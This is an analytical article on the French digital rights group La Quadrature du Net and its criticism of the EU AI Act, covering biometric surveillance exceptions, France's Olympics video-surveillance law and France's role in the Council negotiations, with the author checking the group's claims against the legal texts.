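# La Quadrature du Net on the EU AI Act and French AI policy, 2021–2024

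## The group and its objections to the first draft, 2021

La Quadrature du Net is a French digital rights association that campaigns mostly against surveillance and censorship. From 2021 to 2024 it opposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Like many other critics of the law, it asked for more bans and better safeguards, but it also objected to the law's basic design, which sorts AI systems by how risky they are. It held that this design served to open a market, and that police forces would end up with more room to use AI on the public.

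Five activists founded the group in March 2008, according to La Quadrature du Net's *History*. They had met while campaigning against software patents and a French copyright law. The group became a registered association in 2013 and took in about thirty new members in 2018. La Quadrature du Net's *About us* lists 21 members, an operational team of eight and an annual budget of around €500,000. More than half of the budget comes from individual donations and the rest from foundations such as the Open Society Foundations. The group works in France with the Ligue des droits de l'homme (the Human Rights League) and a magistrates' union, among others, and in Brussels with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations.

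Much of the group's reputation comes from lawsuits, the longest of which concerns Hadopi, a 2009 law against file sharing. Under that law a public authority collects the IP addresses of people who share files, obtains their names from internet providers and sends them warnings, which can end in a fine. In 2019 the group asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the central decree. The case went through the Constitutional Council to the EU's Court of Justice, where the group lost on the main principle. The court accepted that an authority may sometimes obtain such data without prior independent review, a precedent the group dislikes. But the court attached conditions that France did not meet, and on 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État ordered the government to repeal the decree's core provisions, as La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) recounts.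 One contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, sees the La Quadrature du Net litigation as the most visible sign that EU privacy protection is fading.

In September 2019, La Quadrature du Net and dozens of human rights organisations launched Technopolice, a campaign against police surveillance technology. It has a public forum, a shared documentation platform and local groups that investigate what their own towns are buying. Their findings support legal complaints. In 2024, for example, the Marseille group revealed a project that used camera software in large railway stations to detect abandoned luggage by identifying and tracking its owners, and La Quadrature du Net (2024) took the matter to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The campaign shaped much of La Quadrature du Net's reading of the AI Act. The organisation already had two years of files on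 what French police and city halls were doing when it read the draft, and it asked whether each provision would stop any of those practices.

### The draft law and its path to adoption

The European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, published its draft on 21 April 2021. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts uses of AI into four levels:

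- **Unacceptable risk.** The law bans these uses. They are few, and Article 5 lists them.
- **High risk.** The law allows these systems but attaches duties, such as risk management and record-keeping. Most of the listed uses are in an annex, Annex III, and they include many in policing and migration control.
- **Limited risk.** Only transparency duties apply, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.
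- **Minimal risk.** No duties apply.

From the Commission a draft goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and to the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Each settles on its own version. Negotiators from all three institutions then bargain over a common text behind closed doors, in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both adopt the result. A regulation, which is what the AI Act is, then applies directly in every member state. The main dates were these:

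- **21 April 2021:** the Commission publishes the draft.
- **December 2022:** the Council agrees its position.
- **June 2023:** Parliament adopts its position, with wider bans on police uses.
- **December 2023:** the negotiators reach a political agreement. On 8 December the supposedly final talks were still dragging on, and a coalition of associations used the delay to publish an open letter, LDH's *Lettre ouverte aux négociateurs de la loi européenne sur l'IA* (2023), against legalising dangerous police AI.
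- **13 March 2024:** Parliament votes for the agreed text.
- **21 May 2024:** the Council adopts it, which completes the process.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The European Commission defended sorting AI systems by risk as a way to keep the law proportionate. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft argued that the law should impose burdens only where a system is likely to endanger safety or fundamental rights, and should leave nearly everything else alone, so as not to restrict trade or raise costs for no gain. The Commission also wanted one set of rules before the member states wrote their own, since differing national laws would leave companies unsure of what they could sell where. In the press release *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the rules would "intervene where strictly needed". She also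 said that "trust is a must", meaning that people will take up AI only if they believe that someone has checked it.

The European Commission's memorandum largely supports La Quadrature du Net's claim that the Commission built the law to promote a market. The draft's main legal basis is Article 114 of the EU treaty, which concerns the internal market, and the Commission named the functioning of that market as the primary objective. Only the restrictions on police use of biometrics are based on the treaty's article on data protection. The dispute is over whether a market law can also protect people from the police, which depends on the details of the law.

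### Reclaim Your Face and what the Commission had promised

Before the draft appeared, campaigners had tried to get a simple ban on biometric mass surveillance into it. The term means the indiscriminate identification or tracking of people in public by their faces or other bodily features. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of associations, ran a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition, for the ban. If an initiative gets a million valid signatures, the Commission must answer it formally but doesn't have to do what the petitioners ask. By La Quadrature du Net's count, the coalition united more than 250,000 people, well short of that threshold, so any influence it had was political.

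It did have some influence. eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* reports that on 8 March 2021, 116 members of the European Parliament from all parties backed the calls for limits in a letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to the trade outlet ActuIA, she assured them that the Commission would go further. The Commission promised the petitioners its "utmost attention", a phrase that La Quadrature du Net recalled with some bitterness three years later in *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue*. That phrase committed the Commission only to considering the petition carefully. It seems fairer to hold the Commission to Vestager's stronger statement, made when she presented the draft, that there was "no room for mass surveillance in our society".

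La Quadrature du Net wrote that earlier versions of the draft had aimed to ban AI for mass surveillance, that people had talked of a moratorium in 2020, and that the Commission then gave in to governments' security agenda. A version leaked a week before publication only partly fits this account. It restricted "indiscriminate surveillance", but it exempted public authorities acting to safeguard public security and did not ban remote biometric identification in public spaces. Forty members of Parliament protested against both points, as Patrick Breyer's *MEPs call on European Commission to ban mass surveillance* records. The published draft did ban one form of such identification by the police, so on this point the Commission moved slightly towards the campaigners in the last week. European AI Fund's *The EU AI Regulation*, a round-up of reactions from organisations it supports, counts the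 bans among the "major improvements over previous drafts".

### The group's case against the draft

La Quadrature du Net set out its objections in an article published in English as *AI Regulation*, subtitled "The EU should not give in to the surveillance industry lobbies". The French original must have appeared some months after the first wave of reactions, between 3 August 2021, when *Le Monde* published an op-ed that the article links to, and 31 October, by which time the English version was online.

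La Quadrature du Net's criticism starts with the bans in Article 5 of the draft. These covered subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour, with consequences for how the authorities treat them) and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. This last practice means recognising people at a distance, from features such as the face, as the camera films. The police could still use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, such as missing children, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The group argued that, with exceptions this broad, the prohibition "is actually an authorisation".

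The group's reading deserves to be taken seriously because software that searches a crowd for one missing child has to scan every face, so a city that wants to use an exception once a year needs the whole system in place all year. But the draft also required a judge or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand, though approval could come later in emergencies, and police could use the exceptions only if their own country passed a law permitting it. Strictly speaking, then, the draft only set limits on what governments could authorise.

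A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) called the biometric rules a *lex specialis*, a special rule that takes precedence over a general one, in this case existing data protection law. That law already allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and La Quadrature du Net also feared that the new exceptions would displace this stricter test. The Commission maintained that its proposal complemented data protection law and left it intact.

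Others who disliked the exceptions gave the draft more credit than La Quadrature du Net, which spoke of a "sham prohibition". The day after publication, Sarah Chander of EDRi called the prohibitions "relatively feeble" in *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* and pointed out that the biometric ban did not cover companies or other branches of government. Yet she also saw "a glimmer of hope", because the Commission had conceded that some uses of AI are too harmful to allow, and campaigners could build on that. In their joint opinion of June 2021, *Avis conjoint 05/2021*, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, also called for a general ban on AI that recognises human features in public places, whether faces, gait or voices.

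The draft banned real-time identification, with exceptions, but classed retrospective identification, in which police run the software on recordings afterwards, as high-risk. La Quadrature du Net asked what difference a few hours make to mass facial recognition. In its view, the security industry had long wanted this distinction, which mainly reassured police forces, above all the French, that were already using facial recognition on a large scale. The Commission justified the distinction in a recital to the draft, on the grounds that real-time identification has immediate effects and leaves little chance to check or correct a match, so an officer may stop the wrong person within minutes. That is a fair point about errors, but the same recital also mentions the feeling of constant surveillance, which may keep people away from a demonstration. The group's question still stands for this harm,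 the one it cared about most, because it hardly matters to people who fear being watched whether the police look at the footage live or the next morning.

The draft classed lie detectors, emotion analysis, border surveillance and predictive policing (software that estimates where crimes will occur or who will commit them) as high-risk. La Quadrature du Net took this to mean that the law authorised them in principle, subject to some extra requirements. However, one recital in the draft warns that a high-risk label does not make the use of a system lawful under other laws, and gives data protection and the use of polygraphs as examples. The group therefore overstated its legal case. It was closer to right about the practical effect, because nothing further in the AI Act would stop a police force whose software met the requirements, and the force could show a certificate of conformity to anyone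 who objected. Chander, too, wrote of a "green light" for discriminatory systems.

The group also complained that the Commission could rewrite the annexes "unilaterally". This was wrong about the list of high-risk uses. The draft let the Commission add uses but not remove them, and Parliament or the Council could veto each addition.

La Quadrature du Net described the Commission's approach as an "impact assessment law", under which anyone may deploy a technology after checking for themselves that it complies. Companies would assess most high-risk products on their own, a point La Quadrature expanded on in 2024. The group's example was Nice, where the mayor's office sent the CNIL its analysis of a facial recognition deployment only a few days before going ahead. That assessment fell under data protection law, so the case is only a single analogy, but it shows that a regulator can receive an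 assessment and still have almost no chance to object. Whether an assessment restrains anyone depends on who can block a deployment and when, and the draft offered little on this for most systems.

The draft regulated relations between those who supply AI systems and those who use them. It gave no rights to a person whom a system had wrongly flagged, and La Quadrature du Net found no recourse or redress for citizens anywhere in the text. The transparency it did provide was towards national authorities. The group knew from Technopolice that this can do little to inform the public, because the organisers of many French experiments had informed the CNIL, which had published none of the information.

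This was probably the least disputed of its objections. EDRi's *EU's AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* makes the same objection, and in November 2021 114 organisations asked for rights and redress in a joint statement that Statewatch published. The legislators partly addressed the objection in the final *EU AI Act*. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work but need not give the person anything. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

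A regulatory sandbox is a test environment where a company can develop and try out a system, with supervision and guidance from the authorities, before selling it. The European Commission said sandboxes would support innovation and lighten the regulatory burden, especially for small companies and start-ups. La Quadrature du Net saw them as an attempt to free industry, particularly the security industry, from the constraints of fundamental rights, so that experiments would normalize the technology.

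La Quadrature wrongly wrote that Article 53 would force governments to create sandboxes, when the draft only encouraged them to. Participants also remained liable for any harm they caused, so the sandboxes do not look like an exemption from the law. The group missed its best evidence, which was in the next article. That article let sandbox developers reuse personal data that others had collected for different purposes, in fields that included the prevention and investigation of crime. Although conditions applied, this loosened an ordinary data protection rule in the area that worried the group. The final law keeps the sandboxes, in a chapter that *Explore the EU AI Act* reproduces under the heading "Measures in Support of Innovation", and requires every member state to have at least one.

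La Quadrature du Net's article has "lobbies" in its title, but its evidence of lobbying is thin. The group pointed out that the exceptions for missing children and terrorist attacks matched what industry and security-minded politicians had requested for years. It also quoted the *Le Monde* op-ed, in which a former representative of the defence and technology companies Thales and Atos welcomed the draft and looked forward to businesses inspiring new norms. The match suggests industry influence, but governments wanted the same exceptions for their own reasons. The group knew this, and near the end of the article it warned that several member states now wanted a separate law for law enforcement, which it expected to have looser limits and even wider exceptions.

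## The negotiations and the French government's part in them, 2022 to early 2024

Member states wrote the exceptions they wanted into the AI Act itself, and the separate police law that La Quadrature du Net had expected in 2021 never came. The main exceptions were already in the position the Council agreed in December 2022. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, criticised that position in a text that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act*. The Council's position kept the draft's narrow ban on live biometric identification by police, with exceptions for threats to health or safety and for finding suspects, and none of the law would apply where a government invoked national security.

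According to EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024), France introduced the national-security exclusion while it held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2022. When the law was adopted, La Quadrature du Net put the French authorities first among the governments that had blocked the law's early promises, and wrote that they bore "a historic responsibility". For a long time, outsiders could hardly check France's role. In *La France doit expliquer pourquoi elle veut affaiblir l'encadrement* (2023), the Human Rights League (LDH) accused France of leading the push for loopholes, but admitted that the closed negotiations made it hard to get complete and corroborated information.

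### The Olympics surveillance law

While France was negotiating the AI Act in Brussels, its government was legalising at home the use of algorithmic video surveillance, which many campaigners wanted the Act to ban. This software analyses camera footage to detect events, objects or behaviour, with or without identifying anyone. A bill for the 2024 Paris Olympics let the authorities try it on images from street cameras and drones. When the National Assembly approved the measure in March 2023, ThePrint reported the government's claim that the software would help protect millions of visitors by detecting "pre-determined events", abnormal behaviour and crowd surges.

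La Quadrature du Net campaigned against the bill in Parliament and in the press. In La Quadrature du Net's *France becomes the first European country to legalize biometric surveillance*, written after the Assembly's vote, the group accused the government of three lies:

- **Biometrics.** The government said that the software had nothing to do with biometrics. The group replied that it constantly analyses and classifies bodies, gestures and gait.
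- **Usefulness.** The government presented abandoned bags and crowd movements as urgent problems for the Games. The group thought people could deal with these better than software, and that the Games were a pretext for an older plan.
- **Technology.** The government never explained how the software decides that behaviour is suspect, in the group's view because most of the people voting on it didn't understand it.

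"Lie" is too strong for the first of these. French law counts bodily and behavioural features as biometric data only if they allow or confirm a person's identification, and software can detect a fall without identifying the person. La Quadrature du Net used "biometric" more broadly, for any analysis of bodies. By its own count, 38 organisations and more than 40 members of the European Parliament had also objected. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother is Watching the Olympic Games* also treated the practice as biometric mass surveillance, and noted that a formal ban was being discussed for the AI Act.

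The French Parliament adopted the law on 12 April 2023, and opposition deputies referred it to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws before they take effect. The Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), a coalition through which La Quadrature du Net made its case, asked the judges to strike out the surveillance article. The deputies argued that the surveillance trial was too long, because it would run until 31 March 2025, months after the Games ended in September 2024, and too broad, because it covered events unrelated to the Games.

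The judges upheld the article on 17 May. In Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), they accepted that automated analysis greatly increases what the authorities can extract from footage, and therefore requires special safeguards. They found enough of these in the law:

- The authorities could use the software only at sporting, recreational or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A risk to property was not enough.
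- A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for at most a month at a time.
- Facial recognition, biometric data and automatic links to other databases of personal data were off limits.
- The software could only alert an operator, and no decision about a person could rest on the alert alone.

The judges added a condition that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply. The deputies had also complained that another article of the same law ignored the EU's draft AI rules. The judges replied that checking laws against EU law was not their job, and that the rules were unfinished anyway.

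La Quadrature du Net had promised in March 2023 to fight to keep the experiment temporary. It has since lost that fight, though not at the first attempt:

- **24 April 2025:** the Constitutional Council rejects an extension that deputies had put into a law on transport security, because it has no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. The La Quadrature du Net (2025) submission on a later law cites this ruling.
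- **20 March 2026:** a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics revives the trial until 31 December 2027.
- **Summer 2026:** a public-order law known as RIPOST extends it again, to 2030, and widens it. The Constitutional Council upholds most of that law on 14 August, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports.

The March 2026 extension supports the group's claim about pretexts. A law for the 2030 Games extended the trial, but only to a date more than two years before those Games. Assemblée nationale minutes show that a supporter of the extension conceded this in committee, explaining that the first trial had been too short to judge the technology and that an experiment should not go on forever anyway.

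A few months later the government asked to extend the trial by three years. In *Amendement n°CL513*, K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), two deputies who opposed the extension, cited a January 2025 evaluation that found many uses did not yet work. In railway stations, for instance, software looking for abandoned luggage had flagged street furniture and homeless people. Their amendment to delete the extension passed, but the government proposed another to restore it, explaining in the text published by the Assemblée nationale that the renewal kept strictly to the trial's purposes.

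The places and durations did change, however. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), police can now use the software around buildings open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, for three months at a time, with no limit on renewals. The group expects this use to become nearly permanent, since prefects had already judged Taylor Swift concerts and football matches risky enough to justify it. It calls the method a "strategy of small steps". Three years of extensions support that description, although not every step the group feared in 2023 has followed, as the original trial's ban on facial recognition shows.

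### Parliament's bans and the member states' exceptions

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that went well beyond the Commission's draft. Parliament wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in public, without exceptions, and most predictive policing. It also wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and at borders, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by presumed traits such as religion or political opinion. On the same day President Emmanuel Macron spoke at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. According to LDH, he preferred developers to regulate themselves and doubted that AI rules should be made at the European level.

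Campaigners now had a text to defend. According to Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*, a coalition asked the negotiators in July to go beyond it and ban automated detection of behaviour in public places. Such a ban would have directly affected the French Olympics law.

La Quadrature du Net joined in with two letters in 2023. It signed the first, Access Now's *EU policymakers*, with more than a hundred other organisations and academics. They made three demands about the police, migration authorities and security agencies:

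- The law should ban biometric surveillance, predictive policing and harmful uses of AI on migrants.
- These authorities should register their high-risk systems in the EU database like everyone else.
- The law should cover the full range of AI in migration control, and should not exclude national security.

The signatories argued that such systems will reproduce past discrimination because the data behind them reflect it. They also worried about companies gaining influence over core functions of the state. The second demand, for a fuller register of high-risk systems, is a little inconsistent with what La Quadrature du Net had written in 2021. It had attacked the whole idea of sorting AI by risk, and such a register only makes sense if systems are sorted that way.

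The second was the open letter of 8 December, and by then the campaign was on the defensive. Seventy organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, and 34 individuals supported the English version, EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). They did not want the law to legitimise police tools such as predictive policing, biometric categorisation and AI "lie detectors". They also opposed a blanket exemption for national security, transparency exemptions for police and migration authorities, and letting companies export systems banned in the EU.

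The letter described the governments' demands fairly accurately. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published the text the Council proposed during those talks. The table compares the main points with Parliament's position and the eventual result.

| Use of AI | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's text, December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time biometric identification by police | Ban | Allowed for certain victims, threats and suspects | Close to the Council's text |
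| Retrospective biometric identification | Only with a judge's approval | High-risk, with a duty to notify authorities | Allowed, with conditions for police searches |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Ban, except with consent | Allowed if the trait has a direct link to a crime or threat | Ban, with an exception for police |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, at borders and by police | Ban only at work and in education | The Council's version |
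| Predictive policing | Broad ban | Ban on investigating someone solely because of a prediction | Partial ban |
| National security | Inside the law | Outside the law | Outside the law |

Parliament won some concessions. The Council's list of crimes for which police could search for a suspect in real time had 19 entries. The final list has 16 and leaves out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. Henning reported just after the deal that Parliament seemed to have won on biometric categorisation, but the exception for the police became clear only from the detailed wording.

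The talks took more than 37 hours over three days. Agence Europe, a news service that follows the EU institutions, judged that the Council had the upper hand on security. Parliament's team was divided. Henning relays a report that one of its two lead negotiators, the liberal Dragoș Tudorache, supported the Council's demands at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats. García Pérez's party governed Spain, which was chairing the Council and wanted a deal. The other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, opposed the demands.

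### How far France led

The best evidence on what each government wanted came out in January 2025. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on interviews with people who took part in the talks and more than 100 documents from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors that prepares the Council's positions. The three journalists work for Investigate Europe, a cross-border reporting team.

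The documents support La Quadrature du Net on national security. At a meeting on 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The word "maintained" fits EDRi's account that France had introduced the exclusion. At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed the French position. One of Parliament's negotiators told the journalists that the exclusion was one of the toughest battles, "and we lost it".

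France also played a leading role on biometric categorisation. On 24 November 2023, two weeks before the final deal, the French government wrote to the Council that it was "very important to preserve the possibility of searching for a person" who expresses a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge. It limited this to people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk. The request is understandable, since police searching hours of footage will want to filter by whatever they know about a suspect's appearance, but the software has to examine everyone in the footage, as it does in a search for a missing child.

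On the other exceptions France had company or was not in front at all:

- **Longer list of crimes.** In late November 2023 France pushed for more crimes that would justify real-time facial recognition, together with Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary.
- **Prisons and borders.** Greece demanded that these be explicitly exempt from any ban.
- **Predictive policing.** Spain, whose police already used it, called it an important tool in October 2023, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland later argued against a complete ban.
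- **Emotion recognition.** Denmark wanted a ban only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia were also critical of extending bans to the police.

So France led on what was probably the most important exception, and on one of the most alarming, but La Quadrature du Net's account understates the role of other governments. No single country can impose its wishes on the Council, and these exceptions survived because many governments wanted them. Even Germany, the country closest to Parliament's position, did little to stop them. It was stricter than most member states on biometrics and predictive policing, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use*, but EDRi found no evidence that it fought for a ban on biometric surveillance in the negotiations.

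The French government did not answer Investigate Europe's questions, so the minutes are the main source for its reasons. It was worried about business as well as terrorism. At the 15 November 2023 meeting, the French delegation warned that, without wider permission to use these technologies, companies might relocate to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role".

### Foundation models and Mistral AI

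A second dispute, over foundation models, arose from the same worry about business. These are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which other companies build their products. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules designed for them, and Parliament wanted to add some. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had an interest in protecting Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that year to develop such models, which the government promoted as a national champion.

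This time France lost on the main point. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed within the first 22 hours of the December talks. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations would have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Smaller models got lighter transparency duties, and most open-source ones got an exemption. The codes remained, but as a way for companies to comply with the rules. La Quadrature du Net's claim that France was to blame for the police exceptions is therefore better supported than its general claim of French success.

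France kept trying in the new year. Shortly before the ambassadors' vote of 2 February 2024, Mangin reported in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* that Paris and Berlin wanted to revisit the rules on general-purpose AI. Copyright was another French concern. According to EDRi, the two governments also tried to assemble a blocking minority, which in the Council requires at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany dropped its objections, and the ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

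Later that month Microsoft and Mistral AI announced a partnership. The French government had asked for weaker rules in the name of digital sovereignty, meaning that Europe should have its own AI companies and not depend on American ones. Mistral, the company it championed, had now made an agreement with one of the largest American companies, which was also about to invest €4 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in France. La Quadrature du Net thought the partnership discredited the sovereignty argument, which it called "entirely misleading".

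That goes further than the evidence. A partnership does not make Mistral part of Microsoft, and a government can sincerely want a domestic developer while accepting that the developer will, for now, need American computing power and customers. The deal does show that lighter rules for Mistral would also have helped Microsoft, both as Mistral's partner and as an AI supplier itself. Anyone defending the French position on grounds of sovereignty had to explain why this benefit to Microsoft was acceptable.

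In the same article, La Quadrature du Net made the more serious accusation that the French government had been "unafraid of conflicts of interest and other forms of corruption" during the negotiations. It named nobody and gave no evidence. EDRi had also mentioned allegations of industry lobbying with a conflict of interest, in connection with France's stance on general-purpose AI, but gave no details. The overlap between what France asked for and what Mistral stood to gain is a reason to investigate, but not proof of corruption, because a government that wanted a national champion would have asked for the same thing.

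## What the group found in the final text, May 2024

On 22 May 2024, the day after the Council adopted the AI Act, La Quadrature du Net published its most detailed reading of the law. The group concluded that all the forms of police AI it campaigns against "seem to be permitted", that companies would largely regulate themselves, and that little or nothing remained of the Commission's early promises.

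"Little or nothing" is hard to reconcile with the list of bans, which grew from four in the 2021 draft to eight in the final Article 5. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, attributes the increase partly to pressure from data protection bodies and campaigners. The additions cover predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping of images, emotion recognition at work and in education, and biometric categorisation by sensitive traits. Of these, the group discussed only the provision on biometric categorisation, which it presented as a permission.

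The strength of the bans depends on their wording. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published in February 2025, when the bans began to apply, explain how the Commission interprets that wording. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They also came out more than eight months after La Quadrature du Net wrote about the final text, but they are still the most useful check on its claims.

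### Live facial recognition

The final Article 5 keeps the draft's ban on live identification by the police in public places. It also keeps the exceptions for finding missing persons and certain victims and for preventing terrorist attacks and threats to life. The police may also use live identification to look for someone suspected of one of the 16 kinds of crime in Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

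The group reported these exceptions fairly accurately, although its phrases "whole range of offenses" and "many others" make the closed list sound more open-ended than it is. The European Commission says, for example, that police may not look for a shoplifter in this way. Some entries on the list are vague, though, and Maggiore and colleagues single out "environmental crime".

The group left out the procedure. As in the draft, the police need prior approval for each use and a national law that permits it. In an emergency they now have 24 hours to ask for approval and must stop at once if it is refused, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company. Without a national law, live facial recognition by the police has been illegal since 2 February 2025, even where the Act's exceptions would apply. The French Olympics law could not serve as that law, because it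 ruled out facial recognition. So the group was wrong to write that the Act leaves the police "a free hand" here, because the Act only lets governments permit such use, within limits.

The group also missed a point in its favour. The ban covers only the use of these systems, so companies can still sell them under the rules for high-risk products. A city can therefore buy and install the equipment before parliament votes on whether to allow its use, and the installed equipment then becomes an argument for allowing it.

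The group overestimated how far the Act restricts algorithmic video surveillance, the subject it knew best. To the group, the ban on remote biometric identification seemed to cover many uses of this software, at least in real time. But the Act defines such identification as comparing people's features with those in a reference database, and software that detects crowd surges or falls does not do this. The European Commission does think that following a suspect from camera to camera can count as identification, but most of what France has been testing since 2023 falls outside the ban even when it runs live.

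### Recorded footage of a demonstration

La Quadrature du Net wrote that police can escape the ban simply by not working in real time. This is true of the ban, but Article 26(10) sets separate conditions for searching recordings, and the group did not mention them.

If someone sets fire to a parked car during a demonstration, the city's police, who have filmed the whole march, may want to run face matching on the footage the next day. The Act applies because they are investigating a crime, but the search is legal because the ban no longer covers it once the marchers have gone home. The European Commission treats a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Running the same search during the march would normally have been illegal, unless the fire put lives at risk, because arson is one of the crimes that the negotiators dropped from the Council's list.

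If the police have a clear picture of an unknown man lighting the fire, they can compare his face with a police database without permission. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, exempts the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from authorisation if it is based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Once the police have a name and want to find the man elsewhere in the footage, they need approval from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They may request approval up to 48 hours late, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

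That division makes some sense, since looking up one face in a database leaves the other marchers alone and searching the footage does not.

The police may not run the software on the whole march just to learn who was there. Article 26(10) bans untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of an offence or a missing person. But the burning car provides a link. An investigator could argue that everyone who stood near it is a possible accomplice and call the search an initial identification, in which case no judge would see it beforehand. However, the Act limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. I would not expect a careful court to accept a list of several hundred names as necessary, but it could only rule on the search after learning of it.

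The police must note each search in the case file, show it to the regulators on request and report once a year on their use of the system. They may not arrest or charge anyone based on a match alone. Countries may pass stricter rules, so France could ban such searches. These duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment deferred the dates for high-risk systems, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records.

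The Act does regulate searches of recordings, so La Quadrature du Net overstated its case on them. But its 2021 objection still holds, because the Act's conditions do little for people who stay away from a march for fear of being identified.

### Sorting people by race, religion or opinion

The group's most alarming claim is that police may use computer vision to infer people's race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. The words it quoted come from Article 5(1)(g), which bans this practice, but the end of the provision exempts labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

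Lawyers can read this in two ways. Maggiore and colleagues take the broad reading, in which the last few words exempt any categorising that the police do. They add that police could buy the images from private companies. On the narrow reading, police may only sort images they already hold lawfully, by features such as hair colour. The European Commission leans towards the narrow reading. Its example is investigators filtering a collection of suspected child abuse images by age, eye colour or scars to identify victims. The Commission also assumes that police must have acquired the data lawfully before categorising it, although the article doesn't clearly require this.

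So the text does not "make clear" what the group claimed, and a court may well reject the broad reading. But even the narrow reading still lets the police do a lot. In the Commission's view, a system that sorts people by skin colour is not inferring their race, and one that sorts them by scarves or crosses is not using biometric data. If that is right, France did not need an exception to search for people wearing a political badge, and the ban does not stop police from filtering footage for headscarves. This would have been a better argument for the group than the one it made.

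### Predicting crime

The group also counted predictive policing among the permitted uses, without mentioning Article 5(1)(d), which bans systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The European Commission gives the example of software that picks out likely terrorists by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It thinks the ban probably also covers a tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

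The word "solely" weakens the ban, because a system escapes it by also relying on something else. The Commission says this other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful", to stop police from adding a token fact. The ban also doesn't apply where software supports a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. For instance, a prison service can use a risk score when deciding on early release if staff are assessing the prisoner's actual offences and conduct. The Commission also excludes software that spots suspicious behaviour in a crowd, provided that a person properly reviews the result. This is close to what the French government wants from algorithmic video surveillance.

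La Quadrature du Net was right that the ban generally does not cover software that scores places. A system that uses past burglaries to select streets for police to patrol does not assess individuals, so the ban applies only if the police use the area's score in a profile of someone who lives there. The group added that such systems also seem to fall outside the high-risk category. This looks correct too, because the relevant entry in Annex III concerns the risk of "a natural person" offending. A police force could then use area scores without any of the Act's duties on data quality, record-keeping or registration, even though the extra patrols will stop people who live in high-scoring areas.

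### Secrecy and borders

The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. The group said that police and immigration authorities had obtained a special exemption from it. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, these authorities must still register, but in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that they can also skip some entries, including the description of the data a system uses and how it works.

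The group's complaint about impact assessments also contains an error. It wrote that publishing them is normally mandatory for high-risk systems, but other public bodies only have to register a summary, and the police are exempt even from that. Despite these small errors, the objection is sound. In 2021 the group had complained that the organisers of French experiments informed the CNIL but not the public, and the final law makes a similar arrangement permanent for policing.

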